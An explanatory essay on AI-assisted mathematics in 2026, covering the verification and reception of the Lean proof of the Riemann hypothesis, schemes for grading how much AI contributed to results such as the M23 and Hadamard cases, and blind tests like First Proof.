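3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

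The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that could not run code, so nothing malicious in the original files could interfere with the check.

Individual mathematicians published their own checks. On the day of the announcement, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that every file compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checking program took less than 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026) reported the same result in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, using computers at the University of Waterloo, where the same program checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems.

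Both men ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Claude helped verify a proof it had helped write. This hardly weakens the result, because fixed checking programs determined whether the proof passed, many people ran those programs separately, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that others could repeat the work.

The mathematicians who checked the proof disagreed about what to call it. The Lean and Mathlib communities called it Alpöge's proof, congratulated him and did not mention Claude. Rubinstein calls it the Alpöge–Claude proof, and checking the proof does not show which name is more accurate.

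### From 250,000 pages to 73

Alpöge also had a version in ordinary mathematical prose, more than 250,000 pages long. He found that Theorem 1 began with an explanation that a real number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. He considered it all unreadable "slop" and released only the Lean code. He says he made the long version partly to amuse himself, so it may not show the best that Claude could do. But neither he nor Claude had a readable proof when he made the announcement.

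Quanta Magazine reports that the four-page note's outline of the argument made no sense to experts, one of whom wrote that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

David Holmes, one of the mathematicians behind the Leiden Declaration, told Quanta Magazine that an author traditionally has the idea, writes the text, takes responsibility for it and can answer questions about it. In this case no one did all four. Alpöge takes responsibility, Claude wrote most of the text, the two of them seem to have shared the ideas, and in November nobody could answer detailed questions about the whole argument. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, requires contributors to disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much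 of it they understand themselves. On the second point, Alpöge says in his note that he presented the proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

He expected others to simplify the proof almost immediately, and they did. The table lists the main attempts to shorten or explain it made in the first ten days.

| People | AI systems | What they produced |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Rubinstein | Claude, Codex and Gemini | A 164-page draft on 21 November, a 265-page version the next day, and later a 45-page outline of the shortened proof |
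| Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic | Claude | A new Lean proof on 25 November, with a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000 |
| Jimmie Adriazola | Claude | A 73-page account that lists the steps it takes on trust |

Sernau's readable edition is about 58 times shorter than the original and proves the same theorems. Rubinstein checked the compact edition the day after it appeared, and all six checking programs accepted it. The original proof's length was therefore largely due to how Claude and Alpöge wrote it, so its 17 million lines are not a measure of how difficult the theorem is.

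The explanations are less complete. In 265 pages, Rubinstein derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two further estimates. He proves the estimates from published theorems. He reduces the main inequality to thirteen other hypotheses but does not prove any of them outright, so a reader still has to rely on the Lean proof for the hardest part.

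McBurnett describes an interactive map by Bartosz Naskręcki that links each part of the proof to the Lean code. The company Axiom extended the proof's method to whole families of number systems, but its result depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet formalized for the purpose. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, discuss the proof.

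### The quasi-Riemann result

Six weeks before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI had released a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Experts found that proof much easier to understand. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number smaller than 1. If that number were 0.9, for example, the error in the estimate of the number of primes up to x would grow no faster than roughly x^0.9, compared with x^0.5 under the full hypothesis.

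Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) identified the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as the most important of the 377 results OpenAI announced on 6 October. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, said that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker version. The proof combined old concepts in a surprising way, although mathematicians had expected that new ones would be needed. It relied partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had developed, and both helped explain it.

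By 19 October specialists had worked out much of what the proof did. It helped that they already knew many of its ingredients and had invented some of them. This also made it easier to establish where the ideas came from, although, as with the unit distance proof, a resemblance to earlier work can't show how the model arrived at them.

The public knows less about the human contribution to OpenAI's proof than about Alpöge's. OpenAI again listed only itself as the author. Outsiders can trace the mathematics of the quasi-Riemann proof, but no one has been named as a witness to its discovery. A witness has described the discovery of the Riemann hypothesis proof in detail, but in November outsiders could not follow the mathematics well enough to test his description.

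### Whether a proof has to give understanding

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that something nobody can understand is not a proof in the full sense. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Proof sets mathematics apart from the empirical sciences because it produces agreement and can pass on certainty.
2. It can do this because a proof gives people reasons that don't depend on testimony. In principle, anyone can go back and check it without trusting anybody else.
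3. To justify beliefs in this way, proofs have needed to be intelligible and shareable, with ideas that experts can grasp and discuss.
4. Ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes. The usual explanation for why they still work is that someone could turn them into complete formal proofs, and many people therefore regard formal proof as the ideal. But a machine can check a formal proof that no person understands, and formal proofs don't remove every source of error.

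They conclude that mathematicians should adopt a different ideal, in which a proof must be shareable, be intelligible and give people insight. The AI-generated proofs have fallen short of that standard.

The first premise is reasonable, but the Lean proof seems to satisfy it. The Riemann hypothesis went from open to accepted in about a day, with far less argument than there was over the Kepler conjecture. The second premise is harder to apply. Anyone with enough computing power can check the Lean proof without taking Alpöge's word or Claude's, but they still have to trust the checking programs. Tymoczko raised the same worry about the four colour theorem. Using several independent checkers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

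The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is mainly a claim about history. Proofs had to be intelligible when only people could check them, but it doesn't follow that they still do, now that a program can check each step.

A rival manuscript shows that a claimed proof can be intelligible and still fail. Also in November, Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page claimed proof of the generalized hypothesis, written in ordinary mathematical prose, which McBurnett describes as entirely human work. A public project of about ninety people, with AI coding agents, formalized it in Lean and found that 293 of its statements were false as printed and that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

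The most direct reply to De Toffoli and Duede is that the Riemann hypothesis is still settled. Many published theorems assume the hypothesis or its generalized form, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption. In 1976, for instance, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that he could guarantee only if a generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. That guarantee now holds, even for someone who understands nothing about Alpöge and Claude's argument.

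De Toffoli and Duede are right that the proof lacked something important. Mathematicians hoped that a proof would explain why the primes behave as they do, and in November this one did not. The Lean and Mathlib communities seem to agree, since they certified the proof and then said they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas. The result was incomplete, but it still had value because it established a true theorem that people could explain later, as they have begun to do.

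### Counting digestion as part of the result

In his public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao argued for rewarding this later work. In passages McBurnett quotes, Tao says mathematicians should put less emphasis on generating proofs, especially on being first, and more on digesting them. He calls canonicalization, in which a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof", the most valuable part of the process. His reason is that proofs are becoming abundant, while journals and prizes date from a time when proofs were scarce.

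Youness Lamzouri's work illustrates what digesting an AI's result can add. According to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*, he confirmed Claude's summer result on the zeta function in a more intuitive way, then used it to prove something new about the primes. He compared Claude to big machines that pull a treasure out of an archaeological site, whereas people dig carefully to learn how it got there.

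Tao found AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because it dwells on trivial points and hurries past the interesting ones. Theorem 1 of Alpöge's long document has the first fault. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, also quoted by McBurnett, are more optimistic and imagine AI agents turning a huge library of machine-found mathematics into something people can use, with mathematicians as its interpreters. Etingof, who discloses that he consults for Anthropic, may be right. If so, rewarding digestion would improve mathematics but would not reserve any part of it for people.

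Counting digestion hardly changes the AI's share of the Riemann proof if the share is measured by labour, because AI systems drafted most of the explanations as well as the original code. Its share by Shapley value could rise or fall. Suppose the discovery and the digestion are each worth 100, and neither people nor AI could have made the discovery alone, so the AI's share of it is 50. Suppose also that people without AI could eventually have explained the finished Lean proof, but the delay would make their explanation worth only 60. The AI's share of the digestion then depends on how well it could have explained the proof alone.

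| Value of the AI's explanation without people | AI's share of the digestion | AI's share of the whole result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 35% |
| 60 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 70% | 60% |

These values are invented, but the 250,000 pages suggest that the first row was the closest in November 2026. If so, counting digestion reduces the AI's share from 50% to 35%.

The calculation treats digestion as a separate project that starts from a finished proof. If discovery and digestion count as one project, the AI's share is 50% in every row, because there would have been no proof to explain if either party had been missing.

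## Grading results by how much the AI did

Few AI-assisted results have a record as detailed as the one for the Riemann hypothesis. Catalogues and benchmarks cover dozens or hundreds of results, so the people who run them sort results into a few categories by how much the AI did. The most detailed schemes come from mathematics. They measure somewhat different things, and a result's category depends heavily on what the people involved choose to report.

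### Separate scales for autonomy and significance

Feng and colleagues, who ran the agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems, proposed a grading scheme in February 2026 based on the numbered levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The scheme has two scales, because an AI can solve a trivial problem alone or play a small part in an important result. The autonomy scale has three levels.

| Level | Definition |
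|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People produced the core mathematics. Any AI contribution was minor, such as a literature search or a routine proof that the authors could have written. |
| C, human–AI collaboration | People and AI both contributed in an essential way. |
| A, essentially autonomous | AI produced the core mathematics without any essential human intervention. |

The scale for significance runs from 0 to 4. A level 0 result would suit a mathematics olympiad or an exercise for doctoral students. Level 1 results are new but fall short of a research paper, level 2 results are publishable in a reputable journal, and level 3 results belong in one of the top five general journals. Level 4 is for once-in-a-generation breakthroughs, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

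The team graded one of Aletheia's four new Erdős solutions A1 and the other three A0. The eigenweights paper got A2, although people had posed its questions, so level A does not depend on who chose the problem. The paper on interacting particles got C2. Level 2 covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, but the team warns that an A2 does not mean AI has reached their standard.

Sometimes a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to a key idea, but the AI contributes no mathematics of its own. Feng and colleagues grade such work H, even if it might never have happened without the AI, so the scale does not measure counterfactual contribution.

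However, the definition of H also depends on what the authors could have done by themselves, which is counterfactual and hard to judge. One of the papers graded H2 concerns algorithms for making decisions under uncertainty. A number theorist had proved a bound that was good enough for the paper's purpose, and Aletheia then found a better bound than any person or other AI system that had tried. Feng and colleagues justify the H by saying that the authors could have supplied the AI's part themselves. They had supplied an adequate bound, but the paper uses Aletheia's better one.

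The team also proposed human–AI interaction cards, which list in order what each person and AI system did and link to the raw prompts and outputs. The eigenweights card lists three questions from humans, each followed by a correct solution from Aletheia. The card for the particle paper shows that Gemini Deep Think fully solved a first question before Aletheia supplied its outline for a harder one. For C and A results, the team suggests that authors publish at least the most important prompts and outputs.

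A card lets readers question a grade, but it can leave out important human steering. For the particle paper, two researchers gave the harder question to several models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. That selection appears in a footnote to the main paper but not on the card. Feng and colleagues also accept that some projects won't fit the format. Alpöge's 41 days of work with Claude would probably be one of them.

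### Catalogues of solved problems

Tao started a public wiki that records AI contributions to Erdős problems, including literature searches and formalizations as well as solutions. It includes warnings that the problems vary in difficulty and that "open" is used loosely. Feng and colleagues report that AI-assisted solutions to problems 281, 333, 397 and 1026 were all announced as new but turned out to have predecessors in the literature.

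In the early results, Tao saw that the more of a solution came from AI, the less difficult or novel it tended to be. The fully autonomous solutions were mostly short and used standard techniques. The unit distance proof of May 2026 broke this pattern, since an AI produced it and leading mathematicians found it surprising.

VibeMathed, a catalogue that opened in July 2026, covers mathematics more widely. Its editors choose prominent results by hand, import full solutions from Tao's wiki and review submissions from readers. It has three tiers for the AI's contribution:

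1. **AI-discovered.** The model produced the central proof or object, and people verified it and wrote it up.
2. **AI co-developed.** The model supplied specific, essential steps in a proof led by people, such as a key lemma.
3. **AI-assisted.** People led the work, but the model did something instrumental, such as building search software or checking proofs.

The catalogue excludes papers for which AI only wrote text, drew figures or ran routine checks. By early August 2026 it held 510 results, compared with 14 dated to the end of 2025. It also leaves out work done without AI, so the proportion of its entries in the top tier doesn't measure how much of mathematics AI is discovering.

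VibeMathed grades verification separately. A formal proof gets the highest grade only if Lean accepts it and someone independent has confirmed that its formal statement matches the original problem. Endorsement by independent experts ranks equally, because experts and proof checkers catch different mistakes. The lower grades, in descending order, are for results that the site or a recognised tracker has confirmed, Lean proofs whose statements nobody independent has audited, unreviewed results, and contested results. The unaudited Lean proofs used to share the top grade, but the editors separated them because the same AI system often writes both the proof and the formal statement. Publication status has its own scale, so a result can be Lean-verified and exist only in a company's blog post.

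VibeMathed also scores a problem's significance from 0 to 100, based on how much mathematicians cared about it just before it was solved and not on the solution. The Riemann hypothesis is fixed at 100, the Jacobian conjecture at 65, the unit distance problem at 40 and a typical Erdős problem at 10. Feng and colleagues instead grade the result, so an easy answer to a famous old question would score much higher on VibeMathed's scale than on theirs.

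### A scheme for science in general

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes four kinds of system. An AI scientific assistant supports particular activities under close human direction. An agentic scientific system plans and carries out multi-step computational research. A self-driving laboratory chooses, performs and analyses physical experiments within a defined area. An AI Scientist forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, and revises theories based on the results. King's main early example of an AI Scientist is Adam, a robotic system that studied yeast genes.

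King's categories describe systems, whereas the mathematical schemes describe finished results. A mathematician might use a model as an assistant on one theorem and have the same model prove the next one alone, so the system's category would not determine either theorem's grade. King's definition of an AI Scientist also requires only "a specified degree of autonomy", and specifying that degree would require a scale like Feng and colleagues'. But King's scheme covers the choice of hypotheses and experiments, which the mathematical schemes mostly ignore because they start from a given problem.

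### Epoch AI's labels and the Mathieu group M23

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, runs FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer program can check. *About FrontierMath* describes four tiers of notability. A "moderately interesting" problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. A "solid result" is one that a strong researcher in the area would be happy with as a typical piece of work. A "major advance" would get the attention of people throughout a broad field, such as number theory, and a "breakthrough" would interest mathematicians in every field.

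Until September 2026, Epoch labelled each solved problem as solved by AI or by humans. The case of the Mathieu group M23 showed the difficulty of having only two labels.

The Galois group of a polynomial consists of the ways to rearrange its roots that preserve every algebraic relation among them with rational coefficients. For example, the roots of x² − 2 are √2 and −√2, and swapping them preserves all such relations, so the group has two members. The inverse Galois problem asks whether every finite group arises in this way from a polynomial with rational coefficients. M23, which has 10,200,960 members, was the only one of the 26 exceptional groups called sporadic that still had no known polynomial. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* rated finding one as a major advance, and guessed that an expert would need 3 to 12 months to do it.

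*The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q* (Huang, Jackson and colleagues, August 2026) gave an explicit polynomial of degree 23. The six mathematicians had started work at a workshop in late May, where a problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics suggested that AI might help with specific groups such as M23.

They looked for a suitable curve with M23 symmetry, from which they could derive the polynomial. Theory showed that the case they chose had exactly seven candidates. They expected none of the seven to have the rational description they needed, because the symmetries of the algebraic numbers would probably shuffle all seven among themselves. They computed the candidates numerically, using software that other mathematicians had published in 2019, and found that these symmetries left one in place. They call this miraculous and have no conceptual explanation for it.

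The acknowledgements say AI wrote none of the text. They list the group's uses of Claude and ChatGPT, including searching the literature, coding, testing hypotheses, ruling out other approaches and "devising computational strategies". The most important decision may have been to compute the seven candidates at all, and the list doesn't show who proposed it. The software was already available, so somebody could perhaps have made the same calculation years earlier without AI, but nobody had.

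On 11 August Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. It explained that it credited a solution to AI only if AI had unambiguously contributed the core ideas, and that it relied heavily on authors' accounts to judge this. One M23 author had said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between human and AI reasoning. Another wrote that people had clearly made some of the most important decisions.

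On 16 September Epoch introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. It said its previous rule had required the AI to work "completely autonomously", which is stricter than the rule it gave in August. If an AI supplied every core idea and a person corrected its mistakes, the result would meet the August rule but not the stricter one.

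M23 seems to fit the new "human + AI" label, but it's unclear whether Epoch has applied it. Epoch's changelog reports that several problems changed labels without naming them, and the last label it lists for M23 by name is "solved by humans". If M23 was relabeled, analyses with only two categories would count it as an AI solution instead of a human one, without any new evidence about who did what, because Epoch recommends treating "human + AI" problems as AI solutions in those analyses.

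### The Hadamard matrix of order 668

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The smallest interesting example has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The number of rows must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4, and mathematicians conjecture that every multiple of 4 is possible. For about twenty years, 668 was the smallest undecided case.

On 12 August 2026 Alpöge posted Hadamard matrices of order 668 and the eleven other undecided orders below 2,000. The announcement, quoted in *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026), described the work as "weekend fun" with two other people "and of course claude". The matrices were easy to check, and Nechita did so on a phone, but the announcement did not explain how the team had found them. Nechita guesses at some combination of new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing power and software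 that kept improving a candidate until it worked.

Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026), in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, worked out part of the method from the matrices. The matrix of order 668 consists of four main components of order 166, arranged in a known pattern with a border four entries wide (4 × 166 + 4 = 668). The first row of each component determines the rest, which reduces the search from 446,224 entries to 664.

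In five of the other matrices, the sequences that determine the components have unusually flat frequency spectra. Under a simple statistical model, at most one in 2⁵⁷ comparable solutions would be as flat, which suggests that the team restricted its search to flat sequences. The order 668 matrix shows no sign of this restriction. This kind of analysis can reveal some of the choices behind a search, but not whether a person or Claude made them.

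On the day of the announcement, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI and said it would revise the label if the team reported that people had contributed significantly to the core ideas. The label had apparently changed by September. *A computational framework for multidimensional loop-cocyclic Hadamard matrices* (2026) cites Epoch's page as provisionally crediting a collaboration between humans and AI.

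Epoch's August decisions on M23 and the Hadamard matrix, made a day apart, are hard to reconcile. The M23 group described its use of AI openly but got the human label because its account was ambiguous, while the Hadamard team got the AI label without describing its method. If the rule is applied this way, people who want their result to count for AI could benefit from saying less about it.

### The Jacobian conjecture counterexample

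A polynomial map in three dimensions sends each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If this determinant is a nonzero constant, the map is reversible in a small region around every point. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, was that a single polynomial map would then reverse the map everywhere.

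Alpöge posted a counterexample in three dimensions on 19 July 2026. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) reports that the announcement credited Anthropic's model Fable with the construction, and that anyone can check the refutation by hand.

van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, writes that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, beyond his use of Claude Fable 5. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985, and he set out to find a route to a counterexample that needed only elementary mathematics and no AI. He succeeded, but he already knew that a counterexample existed and what one looked like. As with the heuristics that Lenat called compiled hindsight, a simple route described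 afterwards is weak evidence that anyone would have taken it beforehand.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a joke that the summer's results began with "one guy bullying his Claude during the World Cup final", which took place on the day of Alpöge's post. This is one of the few public clues about how the work happened. If Alpöge did have to keep pushing the model, his persistence was a form of steering, but we can't tell from a joke how much steering he did.

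### Grading the three cases

The table applies the definitions of Feng and colleagues and of VibeMathed to what is publicly known about the three results. Neither has published these grades.

| Result | Feng and colleagues' autonomy level | VibeMathed tier |
|---|---|---|
| M23 | H or C | AI-assisted or AI co-developed |
| Hadamard matrix of order 668 | H, C or A | Any of the three |
| Jacobian counterexample | C or A | AI-discovered |

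Under both schemes, AI did more for the Jacobian counterexample than for M23. The Hadamard matrix can't be placed in either scheme without knowing who devised the search. It would be A and AI-discovered if Claude did, but H and AI-assisted if people did and Claude only wrote routine code.

The schemes can grade the Jacobian counterexample differently because they use different criteria. VibeMathed's tiers depend on who produced the central object, which Alpöge says was Fable. Feng and colleagues also consider whether a person intervened in an essential way. If Fable succeeded only because Alpöge told it what kind of map to look for, the result would be a C on their scale but still belong in VibeMathed's top tier.

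The sharper disagreement over M23 is with Epoch. Suppose the AI systems did only work that the six mathematicians could have done themselves, but without AI the project would have taken so long that they would have given up. Feng and colleagues would probably grade the result H. Epoch would choose its third label, "human + AI", which it introduced for results that people would probably not have reached without AI.

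### Author statements and transcripts

Most grades are based on a few sentences by the authors. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) states that the main idea and framework are Gao's and that Claude Fable 5 "assisted in the proofs and in the writing". This is clearer than many disclosures, but it could describe an H or a C, depending on whether any of the AI's proofs were both essential and beyond what Gao would have managed alone. The M23 acknowledgements have the same limitation because they list tasks but not how much each one mattered, which a grader needs to know. Authors may not know this either, particularly after months of mixed human and AI work. In *Every sporadic simple group is a Galois group over Q*, Jackson (2026), one of the M23 authors, made the role of the AI tools one of the subjects of a talk in September.

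A transcript is better evidence because readers can see when an idea first appears and who introduced it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a well-documented case from March 2026, which involved a conjecture about hypergraphs that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 but failed to prove. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from a model, the full transcript is public, and other models later solved the problem too. This made the grade for autonomy fairly secure, but the grade for significance was in doubt because Epoch dropped the problem in July after deciding it was not notable enough for the benchmark.

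Even a complete transcript of the successful conversation omits the conversations people abandoned and their reasons for choosing that problem. Much less information is usually available for the most impressive results. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtained their best results.

### Measuring the information in prompts

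If transcripts are available, it is tempting to replace the grader's judgement with a measurement. The simplest one, comparing the number of words that people and the AI wrote, is almost useless, since a long prompt may consist mostly of formatting instructions. Xie and colleagues made a more careful proposal in 2024, in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*. They asked how much easier the human input makes it to predict the AI's output. If x is the human input, y is the output and p is the probability that the model assigns, the human share is

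[log p(y given x) − log p(y)] / [−log p(y)].

The human share is the information in the output that the human input accounts for, divided by all the information in the output. Both are measured in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. If a text contains 1,000 bits of information without the prompt and 400 bits once the prompt is known, the prompt accounts for 600 bits, so the human share is 600/1,000, or 60%.

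This measure is a reasonable way to tell how far a person determined the wording of an essay, but in research a tiny amount of information can decide whether there is a result at all. Suppose a model tries to prove a false conjecture in 1,023 runs out of 1,024. In the remaining run it looks for a counterexample, and it always finds one when it looks. If a person tells it that the conjecture is false, it looks every time. The hint makes the successful output 1,024 times as probable, so it provides log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. If the full answer contains 20,000 bits, the human share is 10/20,000, or 0.05%. But the hint raised the chance of success from about 0.1% to 100%, so the person's counterfactual contribution is about 99.9% of the result's value.

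Something similar may have happened soon after the Jacobian conjecture was disproved. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) disproves a conjecture about averages of polynomials in normally distributed variables. According to the paper, ChatGPT produced the first counterexample without human intervention after the initial prompt. But that prompt said that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a small counterexample to the Gaussian one might therefore exist. Mathematicians had already proved that the Gaussian conjecture implies the Jacobian one, so the prompt in effect told the model that a counterexample existed for some number of variables. The result could still be an A on Feng and colleagues' scale, because all the human input was in the question. Nobody has reported testing the same model without the hint, which would help show how much the hint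 mattered.

Choosing the question can be a hint too. Mowshowitz observes that often the only barrier to a result is asking the right question and letting the model work. After OpenAI announced that its Astra model had proved that some groups are not sofic, two other models produced proofs through their ordinary chat interfaces. The people who prompted them already knew that an AI could solve the problem, and measuring the prompt would not capture that knowledge.

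Human contributions are also hard to measure when they take the form of generic advice. *Vibe Reasoning* describes how people helped GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro solve a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad that autonomous systems had failed on. The human prompts began as hints about the problem and developed into general instructions, such as to verify a claim with code. These instructions contain almost no mathematics, so measuring the final prompts would show only a small human share. It would miss most of the work people did to refine the prompts over repeated attempts at this same problem and to decide which model should explore and which should write the proof.

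### Agreement between graders

A grading scheme is useful only if people who apply it to the same evidence usually reach the same grade. Feng and colleagues, VibeMathed and Epoch have not reported any test of this. Feng and colleagues chose broad levels to reduce subjective disputes, but they graded their own results and don't say whether outside mathematicians would have given the same grades.

Graders might disagree about how much the AI did, because published papers describe the same results differently. For the Jacobian counterexample, Gao writes that Alpöge refuted the conjecture and doesn't mention AI in that sentence. *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over ℂⁿ and its Complete Resolution* (2026) says that Alpöge found the counterexample "with the assistance of" Claude Fable, and *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) describes it as "found using AI". For the Hadamard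 matrices, Egan and colleagues name three people, while *An explicit half-flip family of 32-modular Hadamard matrices* (2026) names the same three and Claude. The differences may partly be a matter of style, since these writers were citing the results, not grading them. But two graders who each relied on a different one of these papers could easily choose different levels for the same result.

A proper test would give several graders the same records and compare their grades, allowing for agreement by chance. A standard measure for two graders is Cohen's kappa,

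κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose each grader labels 90 of 100 results C and the other 10 A, and they agree on 82 of them. Their κ is 0, because two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of results. The test would also be more informative if the graders saw each result twice, first with only the authors' statement and later with the full transcript. Better records would solve the problem if the graders disagreed only the first time, but the definitions would need work if they still disagreed after seeing the transcript.

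## Tests in which the AI works without expert help

Some tests keep experts out of the work from the start and see how far the AI gets, so graders don't have to work out afterwards what people and the AI each did. If the AI still reaches the result, expert input wasn't necessary for the stage being tested. Such a test measures V(AI alone), which can't be determined from a finished joint project.

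A failure is less informative than a success, because the AI might have succeeded on a second try, with a better prompt or with more computing power. Even without expert help, someone still chooses and states the problem, writes the prompt, decides when to stop, picks which outputs to keep and checks them.

### First Proof

A good test problem needs a proof that experts know and the AI can't have seen. Eleven mathematicians started First Proof, a project that takes such problems from its members' unpublished research. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions in *First Proof* in February and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. Each answer had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. Most questions came from lemmas, the intermediate steps of larger papers.

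The project tests only the last stage of research, when the question is already clear. The mathematicians write that most of the important parts of modern research come earlier, in working out what the question is and developing a framework for it. They also found it hard to identify suitable lemmas in their papers. Isolating the right lemma is part of the work of proving the larger theorem, and the mathematicians did that part for the AI.

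The first round's rules prohibited mathematical help from people, but anyone could take part and the organizers did not enforce the rules. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that language models collectively solved at least six of the ten problems. It adds that some solutions were almost impossible to check, and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much mathematicians had guided the AI. OpenAI said that for some problems, people had selected the best of a few attempts to submit.

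This kind of selection can make a large difference. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of proving a lemma on each attempt. The chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If a mathematician can recognise a correct proof and submits only that one, the system appears more than twice as reliable as it is.

### Blind refereeing in the second round

For the second round, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four systems on ten new problems between 28 May and 1 June. After receiving the problems, each system had up to 24 hours and got no further human input. Three of the four were harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times and combine or check their answers.

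| System | Main model | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | $3,186 for nine problems |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1,014 |

Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions, two or three to each solution. They knew the systems only by random animal names. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected, and the first two ratings counted as passes. A correct and comprehensible proof had to get at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations were, so a pass means the mathematics was right or easily fixed.

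Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. Two more had a solution that might work after major repairs, and no system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, in metric geometry. The total of seven combines the best results of four systems, but Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best single system got six or seven problems basically right.

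The ten problems were probably harder for AI than a typical lemma with a proof of the same length, so 70% may not be the share of such lemmas that these systems could prove. The organizers wanted problems that no standard approach would solve, and they dropped two candidates whose answers followed quickly from the literature. In preliminary tests, several public models failed on all ten final problems.

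How long a problem had taken people was a poor guide to whether the AI could solve it. Three specialists had needed four to five weeks for a problem on random processes, and a system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. The metric geometry problem had taken Larry Guth about two weeks, using only a third of his working time.

The systems also depended on human ideas. Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had published in 2025. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that someone without it might need years. Three systems solved it without expert help during the run, but all of them took the main idea from his proof and adapted it. Some kept his labels for the parts of the diagram, and two did not cite his paper.

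The people who built the harnesses contributed in a different way. On a probability problem, ProofCouncil passed while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which uses the same main model, was rejected. The harness may explain the difference, but each system had only one run, so it could also have been luck. ProofCouncil's builders had not seen the problem, so they supplied a general method of working rather than a hint.

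### The 700 Erdős problems as a funnel

First Proof's problems all had known solutions, unlike the 700 Erdős problems described earlier. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) used AI to screen proposed solutions to the Erdős problems, then human experts to judge the ones that remained. The paper reports both failures and successes, so readers can calculate a success rate for each stage.

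| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 | 100% | |
| Candidate solutions after AI screening | 212 | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Candidates that experts could grade | 200 | 28.6% | 94.3% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Answered the intended question | 13 | 1.9% | 20.6% |
| Seemed to be new | 5 | 0.7% | 38.5% |

The other eight of the 13 solutions were already in the literature. The relevant success rate is 1.9% for tidying up the database, where finding an old solution is as useful as producing a new one, and 0.7% for measuring how often the AI solved an unsolved problem.

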